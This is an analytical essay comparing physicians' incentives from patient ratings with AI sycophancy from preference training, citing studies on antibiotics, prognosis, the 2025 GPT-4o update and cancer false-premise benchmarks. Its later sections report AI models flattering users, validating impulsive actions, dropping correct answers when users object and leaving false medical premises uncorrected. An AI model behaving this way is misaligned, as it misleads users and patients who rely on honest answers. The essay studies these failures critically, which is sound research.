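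Whether five points matter depends on how an employer uses the ratings. According to Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018), Martinez pointed out that physicians are often judged by percentile, so a small gap can change their rank a lot. In her study, the doctors in the top quarter for satisfaction all prescribed antibiotics in at least half of their visits. Nearly all of those above the 90th percentile did so in more than three-quarters of visits, though that group included only eight or nine of the 85 doctors. Based on figures from Kambam and colleagues, a doctor who never prescribed anything would get five stars from about 92% of patients, compared with an average of 95%. A doctor whose bonus depends on rank could lose it over that difference, even though a patient would hardly notice it.

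Some physicians refuse requests and still get high ratings. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine in which paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 1.5 times the odds of a five-star rating. Longer visits went with better ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic. In those visits, each extra six seconds went with 3% higher odds of five stars, or about a third higher for an extra minute. Parents may have been rewarding the explanation, although friendly doctors may both talk for longer and get better ratings.

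The drop in ratings also seems to depend on what the patient hoped for. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for them (odds ratio 0.39). If the same is true of prognosis, an honest answer would lower an oncologist's ratings only a little among patients who want the facts, but more among those hoping to hear about a cure.

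But most patients in Coping With Cancer wanted an estimate of their life expectancy, so an oncologist who gave one was granting a request, unlike a doctor who refuses a prescription. *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology*, a review of studies in cancer care, found that patients were more satisfied when they received a lot of information and had longer consultations. The research on antibiotics is therefore a better guide to cases where an oncologist refuses a patient's request for more chemotherapy than to cases where a patient asks how long she has.

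### Satisfaction and mortality

Fenton, who later led the analysis of recorded oncology visits, also studied whether satisfied patients fare better. Fenton's team used a national survey of 51,946 US adults from 2000 to 2007. Four of the five satisfaction questions were about communication, much like those in the 2012 cancer survey, and the fifth asked for an overall rating of care.

The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. Over an average of nearly four years, their risk of death was 26% higher (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). Fenton and colleagues suggested that physicians might please patients by giving them unnecessary treatment, some of which does harm.

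This explanation doesn't easily account for the size of the effect. In an invited commentary quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich found it worrying that the excess in deaths was so much larger than the excess in hospital admissions. The most satisfied patients were about 1 percentage point more likely to enter hospital in a given year. About 4% of all patients died during the study, so a 26% higher risk of death adds about 1 percentage point over nearly four years. By this rough calculation, if the extra admissions continued at the same rate and caused all the extra deaths, about one in four of those admissions would have had to be fatal. Extra prescriptions could account for some of the deaths, but probably not most.

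Illness is a simpler explanation. Very sick people see their doctors more often, may come to depend on them and rate them highly, and are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for health, past spending and chronic disease, and the association became stronger (hazard ratio 1.44) when they left out patients who rated their health as poor or had three or more chronic diseases. But cancer was not among the eight diseases they counted. A woman with metastatic cancer who described her health as "fair" could have stayed in the analysis, even though she would have been much more likely to die than other patients who gave the same answers.

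The risk of death did not rise steadily with satisfaction either. The two middle quarters had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, both compatible with no difference from the least satisfied patients. If pleasing patients were dangerous, the risk should have risen somewhat in these groups, unless the harm begins only at the very top of the scale. The study is weak evidence that satisfaction causes deaths, but it shows that high ratings do not guarantee better survival.

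### Reviews that link good ratings with good care

Most research, however, links better patient experience to safer and more effective care. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies of patient experience, safety and clinical effectiveness. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, 77% of the results were positive, 22% showed no association and under 1% were negative. The primer describes these as shares of the studies, but one study out of 55 would be nearly 2%, so the figures presumably count individual associations. If so, studies that tested many outcomes carry more weight.

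The primer also cites research in which satisfied patients followed their treatment plans more closely and returned to hospital less often. Manary and colleagues (2013) defended patient surveys on similar grounds in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that surveys work best when they ask about a particular episode of care soon after it happens. Fenton and colleagues used a survey that asked about all of a patient's care over twelve months.

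These studies are observational too, and patients' illness can bias the results towards a link between high ratings and good outcomes. A patient whose operation goes well has reason to rate the hospital highly, so good outcomes may produce good ratings. Many of the studies also compare hospitals, and a well-run hospital may have both politer staff and fewer infections.

Still, it makes sense that ratings would reflect quality where patients can see it. A patient knows whether anyone answered the call bell or explained how to take her tablets, and such failures can put her back in hospital. She usually can't tell whether her oncologist's prognosis was honest. A hospital could therefore improve its scores by taking better care of patients without its oncologists becoming more candid, and this would count as a success in the reviews.

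### The pain questions

Medicare has already changed its payment formula once because of fears about what rewarding patient ratings leads doctors to do. The HCAHPS survey used to ask patients who had needed pain medicine how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help, and the answers counted towards hospital payment. As deaths from opioid painkillers rose, physicians and members of Congress worried that hospitals were pressing doctors to prescribe opioids to protect the hospitals' scores.

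In 2016 CMS decided to remove the pain questions from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 financial year. It did so as a precaution, although three of its officials, Tefera, Lehrman and Conway, had argued in a medical journal that year that there was no empirical evidence that prescribing fewer opioids lowered a hospital's scores. In 2018 the agency replaced the questions with others about how staff talked to patients about pain, and in 2019 it dropped those too, after Congress legislated on the matter.

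The best-known study of the issue supported the officials. Jay Lee and colleagues (2017) used data on about 31,000 patients at 47 Michigan hospitals to compare opioid prescribing after surgery with the hospitals' scores on the pain questions. Hospitals that prescribed more opioids did not score higher. That suggests prescribing more was a poor way to raise scores, but doctors may have believed otherwise and prescribed accordingly. Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians named fear of a bad rating as one reason for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

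### Whether rating pay has made oncologists less candid

None of this shows that tying pay to patient ratings has made oncologists less candid. The studies of requests and antibiotics measured how patients rate physicians but did not test whether tying pay to those ratings changes what physicians do. Weeks and colleagues did not analyse how the physicians in their survey were paid.

The closest evidence on pay is a 2009 study, cited by Fenton and colleagues, in which physicians whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Patients often want these scans and seldom need them. The finding is consistent with physicians responding to the incentive, though practices that pay for satisfaction may differ in other ways, such as owning a scanner. Many oncologists would presumably be more reluctant to soften a prognosis for a bonus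 than to order a scan, because it takes longer and means misleading a patient they may see every few weeks until the patient dies.

A direct test would record oncologists' consultations before and after their employer began to pay them more for high patient ratings, and compare them with consultations at a similar practice that did not change its pay. Coders would have to judge whether each statement about prognosis matched what the oncologist privately believed. The researchers would also need to ask patients what they had understood, because an oncologist could still say "incurable" in every consultation but spend less time on it.

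Fenton and colleagues suggested that relaxing satisfaction incentives might encourage physicians to prioritise truthful conversation, despite the risk of displeasing some patients. If tying pay to ratings does discourage candour, that should help. But physicians were softening prognoses well before Medicare tied payment to ratings, often because they thought hope was good for patients, and changing how they are paid would not remove that motive.

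## Whether training AI on user approval rewards flattery

In preference training, developers use people's ratings to change the AI model itself, whereas physicians can ignore a bonus for high ratings. If people reward flattery, we might therefore expect ratings to encourage it more in AI assistants than in oncologists. There is good evidence that people often prefer agreeable answers, but weaker evidence that AI models learn to flatter from preference training.

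### How the two kinds of rating work

Suppose a woman with stage IV colorectal cancer asks her oncologist whether chemotherapy will cure her, then goes home and asks a chatbot. The oncologist answers during a visit that also covers scans, side effects and scheduling. Some weeks later, she gets a survey to rate her doctors' communication. She might give the chatbot's answer a thumbs-up within seconds. Or a paid annotator, who probably doesn't have cancer, might choose the better of two answers to a similar question.

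| | Oncologist | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | The patient | A user, a paid annotator or another AI model |
| What they rate | Months of care, often from several doctors | One answer, often next to an alternative |
| When | Weeks or months later | Usually at once |
| What the rating changes | Perhaps pay or reputation | The model's later answers to everyone |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on good example answers written by people or other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes new answers to many prompts. OpenAI scores these answers using reward signals and adjusts the model to make the kinds that score well more likely. User approval is only one of these signals, and others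 measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

The adjustment depends on how each answer's rating compares with the others. In one common method, GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The developer takes each answer's rating, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In an invented example, users give scores out of 10 to four answers to the woman's question.

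| Answer | Rating | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| "It very well could, so stay positive." | 8 | +1.34 |
| "Some people do remarkably well." | 6 | +0.45 |
| "It can help you live longer." | 4 | −0.45 |
| "It can help you live longer, but it will not cure the cancer." | 2 | −1.34 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If the ratings had been 95, 94, 93 and 92 out of 100, the adjusted scores would have been almost the same, even though users would have liked all four. A small but consistent preference for agreeable answers can therefore have a large effect over many rounds of training. Physicians whose employers rank them by percentile have a similar problem.

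The comparison with physicians is imperfect because they face restraints that an AI model does not. An oncologist who falsely promises a cure may face a complaint or a lawsuit, and would have to see the patient again when the cancer returned. An AI model has only the restraints its developer builds in, such as a reward for correct answers, and the developer decides how much weight to give them.

A patient's rating also reflects a relationship, in which an oncologist can earn enough trust that one unwelcome conversation doesn't destroy it. A grader comparing two AI answers sees the frank one beside the flattering one. An expert might then spot the flattery, but a grader who cannot tell which answer is true will probably choose the more pleasant one.

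### The evidence that people reward flattery

The usual account of AI sycophancy goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, then looked for its source in the comparisons that developers train models on. They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two answers. For each pair, the researchers recorded 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice.

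With other features held constant, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, but they were also more likely to choose a truthful one. Training on approval therefore rewards both agreement and truthfulness, and the result depends on how often the two conflict and whether the grader can tell. Most people can recognise agreement immediately but may not know enough to check a claim about chemotherapy.

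The best-known real case came two years later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

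In that statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

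User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and tracks what they click, which answers they choose and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company relied on the users' response and released the update. User approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, so a test based on approval was unlikely to catch the problem.

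OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The company called it an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including some to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the new signal. Still, it had better access to the evidence than anyone outside the company, and little obvious reason to blame its own training methods if it thought they had not contributed.

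OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users find out they got bad advice and hold it against the assistant. The Houston video trials give some reason to doubt that they would hold it against the assistant, since viewers hardly changed their view of a hopeful physician's compassion after learning the patient had got worse. OpenAI later promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, which does not depend on users noticing the harm.

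Experiments on advice about personal conflicts also suggest that users may not notice flattery. In two studies from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues compared people who used a sycophantic model with people who used a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

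The sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This omission could mislead a user even if everything in the answer was true.

If people say they will return to a model that flatters them, a company that measures long-term satisfaction by repeat use could again reward flattery. However, the participants rated a single experience and predicted their own behaviour. The results do not show whether they would still prefer the model after its advice had ended a friendship. The experiments also used a model that was already sycophantic, so they explain why approval might reward flattery but do not show that training on approval produced the flattery in the assistants people use.

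### Sycophancy before preference training

If approval teaches models to flatter, sycophancy should rise when preference training begins. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the intermediate versions needed to check this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three smaller models whose developers have done so, and gave each version three tests:

- a pushback test, which counts how often a user's objections make the model drop a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question for a wrong one;
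- an opinion test, in which a user describes their views and the model chooses between two positions;
- a social test, which looks at advice and counts how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
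| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged.

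The 92% figure slightly overstates the importance of the earlier stages. In the opinion test, a model that agreed with users half the time would be neutral, so only agreement above 50% suggests sycophancy. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference training, so it already had 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training.

Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. How developers do preference training may therefore matter more than whether they do it. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came at a later stage, when its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers, so user approval does not obviously explain it.

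Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed answers that agreed with a user and answers that did not, then calculated the average difference in activity between the two. Adding this difference to the internal activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made them about twice as sycophantic on 20 prompts, but it barely changed OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset produced the same pattern of activity.

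Fine-tuning data scored about as high as preference data in two of the three models. Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

The same analysis partly supports the older account. In all three models, the answers that won comparisons scored higher for sycophancy than those that lost, although the models did not reliably become more sycophantic as a result. Many of the example answers used in fine-tuning also came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so a small model could learn flattery from them that human approval had originally taught to another model. Yang and colleagues also checked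 one separate dataset of human preferences, which scored lower than the data from either stage, but they describe this result as preliminary.

Some physicians softened prognoses before anyone paid them for ratings. Similarly, a model that has learned from examples of supportive answers may flatter users even without being rewarded for their approval. If so, removing that reward would leave much of the flattery in place.

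### Accepting a claim and giving in to an objection

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about when in training sycophancy begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think this is partly because researchers have combined two behaviours: agreeing with a wrong answer that the user states in the question, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They tested both with multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of models from five families.

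Every base model already tended to accept a claim in the question, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Base models largely kept their answers when met with a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", but every version with further training gave in more often than its base model did. Some of those versions had only been fine-tuned, so giving in to objections also seems to begin before preference training.

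This conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose base models often gave in on the pushback test, even though both teams tested the base model underlying Tülu 3. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' simulated user, after objecting, also claimed expertise, gave arguments and cited sources. A base model may keep its answer when asked "Are you sure?" but accept a wrong answer that comes with a citation.

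Yao and colleagues also point out that counting changed answers can hide how much a user influences a model. Suppose one model gives the right answer three times the probability of a particular wrong one, and another gives it 30 times the probability. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by four, the odds of right to wrong become 3 to 4 in the first model and 30 to 4 in the second. Only the first model changes its answer, although the claim shifted the odds by the same factor in both. Further training tends to make models more certain, so the falling scores in the pushback test may partly reflect greater certainty rather than greater independence from the user.

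### When people prefer the more agreeable answer

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. A patient who correctly says that her chemotherapy cannot cure her should hear that she is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Meta, therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether an answer was sycophantic.

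They examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. An AI grader placed each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time when judging whether the agreement was inappropriate.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin |
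|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreeable answers weak. However, many pairs in the first two datasets were equally agreeable, so they could not show a preference. When the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, the figure was about 52%. For comparison, the Houston patients who watched both physicians preferred the optimistic one by 35 points.

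Sharma and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the dataset with the largest overall margin. Their finding holds up in that dataset, but researchers who had started with Community Alignment might never have proposed that human approval causes sycophancy.

The margins also depend on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
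| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People often preferred agreement when it was appropriate, which weakens the claim that they simply like flattery. But if most users in the training data are right, agreeing with them will usually earn a reward, and a model may still learn to agree without checking.

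The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring than the overall figures suggest. The margin there was largest for invalid claims about morals or relationships (23.4 points), where users most needed correcting. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to live feedback, because real users vote on answers to their own prompts. The HH-RLHF raters were crowdworkers asked to choose as if the request were theirs, and the Community Alignment raters took part in a study of differing values. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People may want agreement more when the problem is their own, but the datasets differ in many other ways, including their questions and the models that answered.

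### Rubrics that reward support and profiles that describe the user

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, which need written criteria, or rubrics. To test whether well-meaning criteria can encourage sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to do so, such as empathy and social harmony, and had another AI model turn each into a rubric. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

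The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO. For each value, they trained one version with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and those trained on its opposite in 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. A version trained with a neutral rubric did so in 37.9%, so emphasising a value raised the rate by only about two points.

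The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. However, the researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice.

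The communication questions that Weeks and colleagues used have a similar weakness, because none of them covers whether the physician told the truth. An AI developer can add correctness as a separate criterion more easily than a hospital can, at least where someone knows the right answer.

Models can also become more agreeable without further training. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short description of the user just before the question, as an assistant with memory might receive. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

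A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, so the increase came from information about the user and not simply from longer input. The effect fell to 2.4–3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those who seemed open to it.

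OpenAI had similarly reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiment used invented users, whose profiles were probably tidier than what a real assistant remembers. Its results show that models are sensitive to this information but don't measure how often real users get worse answers because of it.

### Small models and public data

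The evidence against the simple account comes mostly from small models. Yang and colleagues tested models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the rubric experiment used one model with about 3 billion. Larger commercial models may respond differently to preference training, but their developers rarely release the versions needed to check.

The data also differed: Yang and colleagues studied preference training on fixed sets of paired answers, whereas OpenAI had added clicks from its own users, who often came to ChatGPT with personal problems and knew only whether they liked the answer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly produces new answers and the developer rewards the best-scoring ones. A model trained this way can become much more flattering than the answers in the original data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues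 did not train a model on the human choices they analysed, so they cannot show whether a margin of 8.6 points would have a small or large effect after training.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because sycophancy can be well established before preference training and still get worse when a developer gives too much weight to live user approval. A large developer could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with thumbs-up data and one without, and asking both the same questions. OpenAI probably had most of what it needed for this test in 2025, but its accounts of the incident include no such comparison.

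### Cancer questions with a false premise

Patients already ask chatbots about cancer, and some of their questions rest on false premises. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, began with 25 questions from a website that supports people with cancer. Three cancer physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13, two other AI models 3.91 and 3.57, and the website's licensed social workers 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often answered questions with false premises without correcting them.

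In one example, someone tells a chatbot that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that companions have told her she will get no treatment, then asks what to expect. The chatbot replies sympathetically and describes palliative care and hospice, but it doesn't mention that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. A family that trusted this answer might never ask about treatment.

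To test this more widely, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had AI models turn them into patients' questions. They kept questions where at least one of three models had failed to correct the false premise, and physicians then checked a selection. The final set has 585 questions. An AI grader counted an answer as successful only if it fully corrected the false premise.

| Model | False premises fully corrected |
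|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 41.4% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 40.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% |

These figures do not show that chatbots miss most false premises, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that models had failed. About half of the original pool came from GPT-4o's failures, so its low score partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The results also include no physician scores on the same questions, and an oncologist in a hurry might miss some of these premises too.

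The benchmark also doesn't measure false hope. In about a fifth of the questions, the patient wrongly assumes that no treatment is available, and in nearly as many, that a side effect is inevitable. A chatbot that accepts these assumptions leaves the patient too pessimistic. Patients underestimate a risk in only 12% of the questions. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models defer to what users say than that they tell patients what they want to hear. It also can't show whether preference training causes this deference, because Zhu and colleagues tested finished models.

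Warning the models about false premises helped, but it created a different problem. With an automatically optimised warning, Gemini-2.5-Pro corrected 88% of the premises, up from 41%. On 150 other questions, which physicians had confirmed contained no false premise, its accuracy fell from 96% to 68%. (The paper's abstract gives less favourable figures of 80% success and 41% false alarms, which do not match its detailed results for this model.)

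Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found the same trade-off with newer models in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They asked models to judge the assumptions behind the cancer questions separately. Gemini-3-Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It seems to have rejected much of what it could not verify, so a good score on false premises may reflect a general tendency to reject assumptions more than medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues rated full answers on a scale from 1 to 5, so their scores cannot be compared with the 42.1% for GPT-5.

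How much this matters depends on how often patients' questions contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues found that about 13% of a sample of 100 ordinary chatbot questions did. Applying that share to Gemini-2.5-Pro's results gives a rough idea of what would happen with 100 questions.

| Out of 100 questions | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False premises corrected (of 13) | 5 | 11 |
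| Sound questions wrongly challenged (of 87) | 3 | 28 |

The warning would correct about 6 more mistakes but challenge about 24 more people who had made none. If missing a mistake and challenging a sound question were equally bad, the warning would be worth using only if more than about 37% of questions had a false premise. This probably overstates the harm, because AI models had already mistaken the 150 sound questions for ones with false premises. Wang and colleagues note that false premises may be more common in medical questions than in general ones.

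The errors also differ in severity. A patient who gets a needless correction may be annoyed or lose some confidence in the chatbot, while the family in the lymphoma example could miss a treatment that works. But if a chatbot keeps challenging patients who are right, they may stop believing it when it tells them they are wrong.
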